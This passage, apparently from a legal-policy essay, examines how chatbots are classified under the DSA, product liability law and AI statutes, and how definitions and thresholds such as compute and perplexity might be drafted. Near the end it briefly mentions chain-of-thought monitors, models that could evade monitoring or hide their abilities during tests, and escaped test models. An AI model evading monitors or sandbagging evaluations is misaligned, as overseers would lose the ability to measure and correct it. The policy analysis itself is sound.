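In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that every ChatGPT user should count toward the user threshold, because ChatGPT automatically determines when to search the web. They cite an estimate that it does so for 46% of queries. How users are counted made no difference for ChatGPT, since its search feature alone passed the threshold in 2025, but it could decide the status of a smaller chatbot.

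### Search engine, platform or neither

When ChatGPT searches the web, there is a simple case for calling it a search engine. It takes a question on any subject, looks for relevant pages and summarises them. The words "in any format" cover a summary as well as a list of links. Recital 119 of the AI Act supports this reading, because it describes a chatbot that searches websites and combines the results into a single answer.

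Lorente and Gardhouse would also include answers that ChatGPT gives without searching. They compare the model's parameters to a search engine's index, because both make it possible to answer open-ended questions from material collected online. This stretches the definition too far, because a model that answers from its parameters does not search any websites at that moment. Answering questions on almost any subject does not make a service a search engine either, since an online encyclopaedia does the same.

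ChatGPT also has some features of a platform. Paying users can create and publish "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files. OpenAI then stores users' material at their request and makes it available to the public, which is what a platform does. Ordinary conversations do not qualify because they are private. Lorente and Gardhouse therefore call ChatGPT a hybrid of search engine and platform, though they note that the number of people using custom GPTs is unknown.

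Others doubted that the DSA covered ChatGPT. In Tech Policy Press's *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, law professor Joan Barata said that it did not seem to be a conduit, a cache or a host. A host stores what its users provide, but a chatbot writes its own answers.

This objection also causes trouble for ordinary search engines, because the DSA calls them intermediary services without putting them in any of the three groups. Lorente and Gardhouse treat search engines as hosts because they store users' queries, and say the same of ChatGPT, which stores prompts. This is a little artificial, since most people who type a question want an answer and don't think they are asking for storage. But legislators clearly meant to regulate search engines, so a court would probably not exempt ChatGPT on a ground that would also exempt Google Search.

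The platform label had another disadvantage for regulators. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that platform law includes "safe harbour", which protects companies from liability for what their users upload. Treating a chatbot as a platform could imply that its answers are somebody else's content. The risk is probably smaller than it sounds, because the DSA's protection for hosts covers only information users provide. OpenAI might use that protection for files uploaded to a custom GPT, but would have difficulty using it for text its own model wrote.

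### What the Commission decided

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had designated a chatbot. Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission called ChatGPT "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The extra duties this brings begin by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI told PYMNTS that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service" and that the company was preparing to comply (*ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*).

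OpenAI's statement refers to one feature, while the Commission's refers to the whole service. The Commission has separated features before, when it designated Snapchat for its social networking but not its messaging (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). ChatGPT is harder to divide, because a person can move from search to conversation in one sentence. Stan gives the example of a voter who asks ChatGPT for the candidates in a local election. The DSA should now cover that request, but it may not cover a follow-up conversation about whom to choose, where misinformation could do more damage.

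The DSA offers a way around this division, because a designated provider must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one. The Commission has said its powers cover the functions behind the service and, "where applicable", related systems, but it has not settled whether that includes chat. OpenAI's first risk assessment should show how much of ChatGPT the company thinks the designation covers.

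Chatbots may also be classified as search engines under other laws. Search Engine Journal reports that under a July 2026 decision, chatbots with search functions can get access to Google's search data if they meet the definition of a search engine in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology companies. Having its chatbot classified as a search engine could therefore bring a company benefits as well as duties.

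### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In the United States, the central dispute has been about liability. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. She blamed the app's chatbots for the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide after long, intimate conversations with them.

Whether the app was a product mattered because of *strict liability*, which lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. Someone harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), Character Technologies relied on the common view that software is a service.

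Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, allowed most of the claims to continue on 21 May 2025. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or that it caused the death. It answered three questions about categories:

- **Product.** The app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app".
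- **Speech.** The defendants could rely on users' right under the First Amendment to receive speech, but the judge was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage".
- **Component.** Google could be liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that it had built the original model and had helped to integrate it into the app.

The legal scholar Eric Goldman criticised all three answers. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it expresses. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory.

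Goldman's criticism of the line between design and expression is only partly convincing. The line is useful for deciding whether an app needed an age check, because a court can do that without reading any conversations. It is much less useful for a chatbot that insists it is human, because that design choice takes effect only through the chatbot's words. Goldman is more convincing about speech, though the judge had left that question open and could have returned to it later.

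Goldman fears that the ruling on Google could make anyone who supplies a model for other companies' products strictly liable for what those companies build. But Garcia alleged much more than ordinary supply, including that Google had "substantially participated" in the integration. A laboratory that only sells API access could argue that its role was different.

The parties in Garcia's case settled, so no higher court will review these answers in that case. Character.AI announced in October 2026 that it had entered bankruptcy and was seeking a buyer (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

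### Later cases against OpenAI

The same question is now before California courts. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose son Adam died, are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn. It also includes negligence claims on both grounds, so a ruling that ChatGPT is a service would weaken the case but not end it.

According to the National Law Review, California has combined a group of such lawsuits under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", although OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service". The publication expects the question of whether chatbots are products or services to reach appeal courts before the end of the decade. Earlier rulings on social media do not settle it. In 2023 a California state court found Facebook "more akin to a service", while a federal court declined to classify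 whole platforms and examined each disputed function separately.

Several other cases concern different questions:

- In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide continue, but the dispute was about whether a parallel state case should block it (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).
- OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).
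- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it planned how she should reduce her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

The epilepsy case introduces another category, the licensed profession. Comparing the chatbot to a doctor suits the alleged harm better than comparing it to a defective machine, because people expect a doctor to know when a treatment plan is dangerous. But the comparison is awkward in another way, because no chatbot could obtain a medical licence, however good its advice was.

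### Software as a product in the EU

EU legislators have already settled much of what is disputed in the United States. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, defines "product" to include software. Its preamble mentions AI systems and covers software whether people install it or use it online, so OpenAI could not avoid the directive by calling ChatGPT a service. The new rules cover products supplied after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

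The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. An applicant unfairly rejected by the recruitment firm's software would need to use other laws.

The preamble excludes "information" from the meaning of "product", which keeps a version of the American line between design and expression. The EU's Court of Justice had drawn a similar line in 2021, in a case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone. A reader was hurt after following a health column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was separate from the printed copy.

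A chatbot's maker could argue that a wrong answer is like the horseradish column, but the comparison is weak because a newspaper works properly as a newspaper whatever advice it contains, while a chatbot's main function is to produce answers. Courts will still have to decide when a bad answer shows that the software is unsafe and when it is only bad information.

### Who is liable after a modification

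Under the directive, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes its manufacturer. Product-safety rules determine whether a modification is substantial. If they set no threshold, the modification must meet two conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
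2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Suppose a start-up licenses a companion chatbot, fine-tunes it on 10,000 romantic conversations and resells it. After the fine-tuning, the chatbot no longer directs suicidal users to a helpline. The fine-tuning would fall far below the one-third compute threshold for making the start-up the provider of a new model under the AI Act. But the chatbot is now more dangerous in a way that its first maker did not foresee, so the start-up would probably count as its manufacturer under the directive and have to compensate injured users. It could escape liability only for defects in parts that its modification did not affect.

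It is less clear whether the original company remains liable if the start-up fine-tuned the chatbot through that company's API. A modification is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carries it out, authorises it or consents to it. The original company runs the training and lets customers choose the data, so an injured user could argue that it consented and remains liable. The company would reply that it agreed to fine-tuning in general, but not to the removal of a safeguard.

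The directive's preamble treats a chatbot as newly supplied if a company substantially modifies it through an update or continuous learning. A chatbot released in 2025, before the directive's starting date, could therefore come under the new rules after a substantial update in 2027. Developers of free, open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects the software causes.

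### Four methods and one shopping agent

The authorities in these disputes reasoned differently. EU legislators relied on text, adding the word "software" to a definition. The Commission also began with the text of the DSA, but called ChatGPT a search engine because of its function. The Florida judge considered function too, but looked at parts of the app separately.

Reasoning from *purpose* starts from what a law is meant to achieve. *Searching for Answers* (Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, Verfassungsblog, 2026) took this approach before the designation, arguing that leaving ChatGPT out would leave major risks to public information unaddressed. Reasoning by *analogy* compares the new system with something familiar. The defendants in Garcia's case compared chatbot output with video games, which the First Amendment protects, but the judge found that they had not explained the comparison well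 enough.

These methods produce different results for an agent that does several things in one session. Suppose a parent asks an agent for a child's car seat, and the agent searches the web, buys a seat from an online shop and explains how to fit it.

| Method | Searching | Buying | Advising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Search engine under the DSA | Outside that definition, since buying is not searching | Covered only where the advice presents search results |
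| Function | Search engine | A separate function, such as a payment tool | Judged by whether the design or the words caused the harm |
| Purpose | Covered, because it shapes what people find | Probably covered if biased search results led to the purchase | Covered if it creates the same risks as search |
| Analogy | Like a librarian | Like a personal shopper | Like a shop assistant or a newspaper column |

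The table mostly concerns the DSA and American liability law. Under the Product Liability Directive, the agent counts as a product throughout the session because it is software at every step. If the agent bought a seat that was too small and the child was injured in a crash, the parent could claim that a safe agent would have checked the child's weight. The agent's maker might call this bad information, but a missing check looks much more like a design defect. The directive would not cover the parent's loss if the agent had only paid too much for a good seat.

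Analogy is the least predictable method, because each side can choose the comparison that suits it. One side might compare a chatbot to a personal shopper, who has to act in the customer's interest, and the other to a newspaper, which usually owes its readers much less. Interpreting a law by its purpose avoids this problem but can extend the law well beyond its wording, and a company might reasonably object that it could not have known its duties in advance.

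Classifying each step by its function gives sensible results, but it can miss harm that comes from the combination. Suppose the agent ranks one shop first because the shop pays for the position, buys the seat there, and then assures the parent that no safer seat was available. The DSA would cover the ranking, consumer law might cover the sale, and the reassurance could count only as speech. The parent relied on all three, and would need a record of the whole session to show how the payment led to the purchase.

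## Ways of drafting definitions that survive technical change

EU legislators finished the DSA's definition of a search engine before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the words "in any format" were broad enough to cover a chatbot's summaries. New York legislators, by contrast, deleted the distillation clause from their law before it took effect. Politics explains part of the difference, but wording matters too, and drafters have several techniques for making a definition last.

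### Four criteria for a legal definition

A legal definition should meet four criteria:

1. It has clear edges, so people can tell which cases fall inside it.
2. A non-specialist can check it with information that is available to them.
3. It fits the law's aim, so it is neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive.
4. It continues to do all this as the technology changes.

Waller's requirements in *Defining artificial intelligence for regulation* also include clarity, ease of checking and fit. Sun and colleagues took their criteria partly from ISO 704, an international standard on defining technical terms, and partly from scholarship on legal drafting. They add that a definition should match how engineers use the words.

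Many existing definitions do badly on these criteria. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) analysed one hundred legal and policy definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would treat a sundial as AI, and another third did not define AI at all. A sundial turns an input, sunlight, into an output that influences people's decisions, so a definition that requires little more than this will include it.

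*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2023) concluded that no existing definition of AI met the most important requirements, and that legislators should not use the term to set a law's scope. Some definitions leave out the worst cases. For example, defining AI as a system that achieves its goals would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians.

### Why the criteria conflict

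Precise wording tends to become outdated quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) compared definitions that refer to human intelligence with definitions that list specific technical capabilities. Those based on human intelligence adapt easily to new methods but are vague, while technical lists give companies more certainty until the technology changes.

Legislators want to regulate danger, but danger is hard to measure. They therefore choose a substitute such as training compute, which is easier to check but fits the danger less closely. Caputo (2025) explains that compute was attractive because regulators could track the chips that companies bought for pretraining and predict roughly how capable the resulting models would be. But evidence was already growing that companies were finding other ways to improve their models. The Institute for Law & AI calls it "governance misspecification" when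 a rule relies unsuccessfully on such a substitute.

Schuett would define a law's scope by what causes the risk it addresses, which may be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as physically interacting with the environment. None of these is enough alone. Supervised learning, for example, is used in both spam filters and weapons. Combining them fits the scope to the law's aim better, but each added condition gives companies another point to dispute.

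Sun and colleagues deal with the conflict by writing two definitions. A *conceptual* definition explains what a thing is, and an *operational* one gives a test for today's technology. The test can change while the concept stays the same. They also cite Tomić and Štimac, who consider the AI Act's definition of an AI system mainly conceptual and therefore insufficient in practice.

### What "technology-neutral" means

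Legislators often promise technology-neutral laws. *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (Reed, 2007) found that people use the term in several senses, and questioned whether neutrality achieves what legislators want.

Technological neutrality can mean that a rule names no technology or that it burdens competing technologies equally, and these two meanings can conflict. A threshold of 10^26 training operations names no technique, so it is neutral in the first sense. But it favours a developer who uses computing power to produce each answer over one who uses it for training, even if their products are equally capable. To treat the two alike, the law would have to mention both kinds of computation, which would make it more likely to need updating.

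### Functional wording

A functional definition describes what something does rather than how engineers build it. For example, the AI Act's definition of an AI system depends on whether the system "infers" how to produce outputs. The Commission's 2021 proposal relied instead on an annex of techniques, including machine learning and statistical approaches. *AI as a challenge for legal regulation* (2023) mentions amendments that would have deleted this list, and the final Act omits it.

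The advantage of this approach is that definitions last longer. The American definition of an "electronic agent" dates from 2000 and still fits software that did not exist at the time.

Functional wording leaves the boundary of the category unclear. Linklaters compares AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, with the arcade game Frogger. Everybody would call AlphaFold an AI system and no regulator would call Frogger one, but no clear line separates them. The category is also very wide. The Law Society of Ireland's *Lack of AI definition gives lawmakers difficult task* points out that it includes both a search box's autofill and GPT-4. Functional wording is therefore safest when few duties depend on it alone. In the AI Act, duties depend mostly on the list of high-risk uses.

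### A broad concept with a test in guidance

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality, and the Commission's guidelines add a training-compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Sun and colleagues recommend a similar pair of definitions, with the concept in the statute and the operational test in a document that a regulator can easily revise. The Commission raised its draft threshold tenfold between April and July 2025, a change that would probably have taken years through legislation.

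But guidance does not bind the Court of Justice, which could later reject the figure. Legislators could add a safe harbour so that a company that followed the published test in good faith would not pay a fine for the period before the ruling. It would still have to comply afterwards.

### Rebuttable presumptions

Under a rebuttable presumption, the law infers one fact from another unless somebody proves otherwise. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. This puts the burden of proof on the company that knows most about the model, and it lets legislators use a rough figure because some of the resulting errors can be corrected.

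A presumption reduces over-inclusion but not under-inclusion, though, because the provider of a weak model above the threshold has a reason to object, while the provider of a powerful model below it has a reason not to draw attention to it. California and New York have no such procedure, so their thresholds can both include weak models and miss powerful ones.

### Thresholds changed by delegated act

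Legislators can also put a number in the statute and let the executive amend it. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The current number is as binding as the rest of the Act, so it gives companies more certainty than guidelines do.

Updating a threshold does not help if it measures the wrong thing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that even if a regulator updated its threshold expertly and often, training compute would become an increasingly poor guide as long as capability also comes from inference and reinforcement learning. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators. Those would have to meet the same criteria,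 and in 2025 the Commission considered benchmarks too immature for classifying general-purpose models.

### Designation case by case

Designation lets a regulator examine an individual model or service and decide that it belongs in the category, without relying on a formula. Third Way's *What are frontier AI models* describes the EU's power to do this for models below the compute threshold. Designation is the obvious remedy for an unusual case that no drafter foresaw, such as a small model with exceptional abilities.

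Designation can be slow even when the facts are public. ChatGPT's search feature passed the DSA's user threshold in the six months to 30 September 2025, but the Commission did not designate ChatGPT until eleven months after that period ended. Evidence about what an unreleased model can do is much harder to obtain than user numbers, and a regulator cannot designate a model it does not know about.

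### Rules that always leave someone responsible

A *residual rule* assigns responsibility to somebody when no other category fits. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive contains a series of them. If a defective product's manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and in some cases against the company that stored and shipped the product. If the injured person cannot identify any of these, a distributor is liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

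A residual rule that holds the last company in the chain responsible does not have to predict the next technique, because somebody sold the resulting model whether it was merged, distilled or pruned. But that company may be able to pay compensation without being able to test the model or repair it. Residual rules are therefore better suited to liability than to safety testing.

A modest version could work for the AI Act's documentation duties. Whoever changes a model could have to describe the change if it has no other provider. The recruitment firm would then write a page about its CVs, without taking on the rest of a model provider's duties. This rule would close the gap in the records without making every modifier a provider, which the Commission wanted to avoid.

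### Clauses that cover derivatives

A drafter who foresees a hard case can name it in the definition. California's vetoed SB 1047 did this with the term "covered model derivative", and New York's deleted clause did it for distillation. Affected companies can then find their situation in the text without having to argue from general principles.

A clause that names fine-tuning and distillation becomes outdated as quickly as any other list of techniques. It may miss merging, and it must also specify how much of the parent model counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting the compute behind a teacher model, which the Commission's guidelines leave out. It also argues that excluding discarded work lets developers leave much of their activity uncounted.

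Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a case that most clauses on derivative models would not cover. A developer uses a regulated model to discover a more efficient architecture, then uses that architecture to train a new model with too little compute to reach the threshold. The new model shares no parameters with the old one and was not trained on its outputs, but it would not exist without it. If that makes it a derivative, lawmakers must also decide whether the term covers models that the new model helps to design, and cases where human researchers contributed most of the idea.

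### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these questions by regulating large developers. Their law would apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. They estimate that five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems. The United States already supervises banks and insurers this way, partly because their products change too quickly for rules about each one.

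OpenAI's o1-mini illustrates Ball and Ramakrishnan's case. OpenAI released it in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The model was much smaller than o1 but could outperform many leading models in mathematics and coding, and they consider it almost certain that the bill's compute threshold would not have covered it. A rule based on the company would have applied to OpenAI whichever model it released.

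The approach also avoids some difficulties in counting compute. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and a law based on compute must specify whether the repeated work counts. Models that continue to learn after release raise a harder problem, because counting everything they do as training would eventually push even modest models over a threshold. An annual spending figure has accounting problems too, but auditors are used to them.

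A law that applies to a whole company can cover conduct that isn't tied to a particular model, such as protecting secret training methods or stopping an employee from sabotaging safety systems. It can also apply before a model is released. Much of the dispute about OpenAI's and Anthropic's escaped test models concerns whether the models were on the market, which would not matter if the law placed the duties on the developer.

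The main difficulty with a spending test is small firms that build on powerful models. The start-up with the distilled student model spent about $160,000 on training it, far below any plausible threshold. A company that downloads a powerful open model and removes its safeguards might spend even less. Neither would have any duties under the test, whatever its product could do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not offer their proposal as the only way to regulate AI, and existing law already forbids many harmful uses. A law could also require large developers to consider foreseeable modifications before they publish a model's parameters, but this would help only if the original developer were large and within its jurisdiction. For example, an American statute would have little power over a Chinese laboratory whose open model an American start-up had modified.

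A fixed spending test becomes less reliable over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is the slowest of the estimates for algorithmic progress, a capability that costs $1 billion today will cost about $111 million in two years. The test would then miss companies that could match today's largest developers.

Regulating companies rather than models still requires definitions. An article in Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory organisation for AI, whose rules would bind "all frontier AI developers". Somebody would have to decide which companies qualify. Classifying ten companies is much easier than classifying thousands of models, but a company near the boundary would still have reason to contest the decision.

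California's SB 53 combines the two approaches because its revenue test applies only to companies that have trained or started training a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would apply on its own.

### Regulating by perplexity

Another option is to measure what a model can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should use a measure called perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. These standards would be voluntary, but legislators could use the same measure in a statute. The draft SAFE AI Act, for example, would let the government restrict how fast capabilities grow.

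Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The tester records the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_N are the recorded probabilities. L is the *loss*, or log-perplexity, and the perplexity is e^L. Both are lower for better models. Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so L is about 1.15 and the perplexity is about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens.

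*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These must be values of L, because perplexity cannot be less than 1. If they use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to below about 2.2.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. He proposes limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. A suitable milestone would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

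Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, endorsed the idea on 30 November and want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve. A statute would need to specify the first limit, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman specified none of these, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

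#### Advantages over compute

Perplexity reflects improvements in training methods. If two developers use the same compute but one trains more efficiently, the more efficient developer's model will have lower perplexity, though both models count the same under a compute threshold. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who preferred perplexity to compute for this reason. A regulator with access to the base model could also measure perplexity without reconstructing how the developer trained the model.

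Comparing scores between companies takes more care. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to −120 for each. If one model divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their scores are 0.92 and 0.75. Measuring per character would remove this difference, and OpenAI employees replied that this adjustment was easy. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), the two companies also test on different data, so only the shapes of their published curves are comparable. A legal definition would have to specify both the unit and the test text.

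#### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but raised three objections to using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the figures that support these objections.

Loss does not reflect what models learn after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

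Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Companies normally have a reason to score well on tests, but under a limit they have a reason to score badly, which is usually easier. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text however capable it is otherwise.

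The last objection is that a law restricting only pretraining would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and found evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

#### How much the measure misses

Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much progress a limit on base-model perplexity would fail to prevent. At a fixed perplexity, capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result applied to the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at best roughly halve the rate of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would apply to them so neatly,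 especially since companies under a limit would work harder on whatever the limit didn't cover.

OpenAI's figures also support Kaplan. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Scores have improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so the measure may be more informative now.

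A legal definition based on perplexity could have a clear boundary and a fairly simple test, but perplexity is a poor measure of the dangers that a law would address, and it gets worse over time. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to those dangers but harder to quantify, and a model that is good at evading monitors might hide its abilities during the test.

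### The techniques applied to three cases

The table tests every technique on the same three products:

- An office assistant whose maker promotes it for any task, built on another company's model.
- The recruitment firm's average of two open models with 8 billion parameters each. Counting the shared base once, the training behind it comes to about 10^24 FLOP.
- The start-up's distilled student, with 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP of training, or about 9 × 10^23 including the teacher's private answers.

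| Technique | Agent without a fixed purpose | Merge of two open models | Small distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional wording | An AI system, but its purpose determines most duties | General-purpose if its abilities are broad, but its provider is unclear | General-purpose if its abilities are broad |
| Test in guidance | Probably high-risk, unless its maker excluded such uses | Firm is not a model provider if only the averaging counts | Just under 10^23 FLOP, so outside unless its abilities override the figure |
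| Rebuttable presumption | Depends on the model inside | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Delegated act | No effect from adding tools | Relevant only if the threshold fell to about 10^24 | Relevant only if it fell below 9 × 10^23 |
| Designation | Possible, since tools and autonomy count | Possible, if the Commission noticed the model | Possible, if the model is general-purpose |
| Residual rule | Maker is responsible | Recruitment firm is responsible | Start-up is responsible |
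| Derivatives clause | Applies under SB 1047's wording, if the original model qualified | Probably applies, if a parent qualified | Applies only if the clause includes distillation |
| Regulating the company | Applies only if the maker is large | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Perplexity limit | Tools do not change the score | Unclear, because a merge has no pretraining run of its own | Probably does not apply, because small models predict text less well |

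Only the residual rule identifies somebody in all three cases, because it ignores how dangerous the product is. Techniques meant to measure danger mostly miss the merge and the student. That may be right, since both are small models and probably do not need the duties designed for the most advanced ones. However, no measure of training can detect the assistant's risks, which come from its tools and users. For agents, rules about intended purpose and permissions are likely to be more useful than a better way of counting compute.

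### Whether regulators use their powers in time

Several of these techniques work only if a regulator acts. The Commission revised its guidelines within three months but took eleven months to designate ChatGPT. By late July 2026, almost two years after the AI Act entered into force, it had not changed the 10^25 threshold. Bertuzzi noted in April that the threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier. Legislators meanwhile amended the Act itself, which is supposed to be slower, without changing the threshold.

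One example cannot show that such powers always go unused, and the Commission had reasons to hesitate. Some evidence supports a higher threshold and some supports a lower one, so any change would have had opponents, while keeping the figure required no decision. The Commission had planned a review for 2026, but according to the internal note that LexisNexis described, it also set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, even though designation is the main remedy when the threshold is wrong.

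California's annual review has a deadline, which helps, but the department responsible can only recommend changes. A stronger rule would make the threshold expire after two years unless the regulator renewed or replaced it and published its reasons. Legislators could also tie the threshold to the largest known training run, so that it rose automatically. That would keep the category small, but it would release developers of older models from their duties while those models were still just as dangerous.

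### Flexibility and legal certainty

Frequent changes to a threshold would make planning harder for developers, who reserve chips and schedule training runs months ahead. A run designed to stay below one threshold could exceed a new one before it finished. A regulator could avoid this by applying each new threshold only to runs that begin at least six months after the change. The Commission's changes would take effect less quickly, but companies would know the rules when they committed their money.

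Uncertainty also affects companies differently. A large developer has lawyers and regular contact with the AI Office, so it can manage under a broad standard that changes over time. The recruitment firm needs a number it can check once and rely on. The AI Act does nearly the reverse, putting the threshold for the most advanced models in the statute, where it is binding and hard to change, and leaving downstream modifiers with a non-binding figure of one third and a general question about whether the model has changed significantly.
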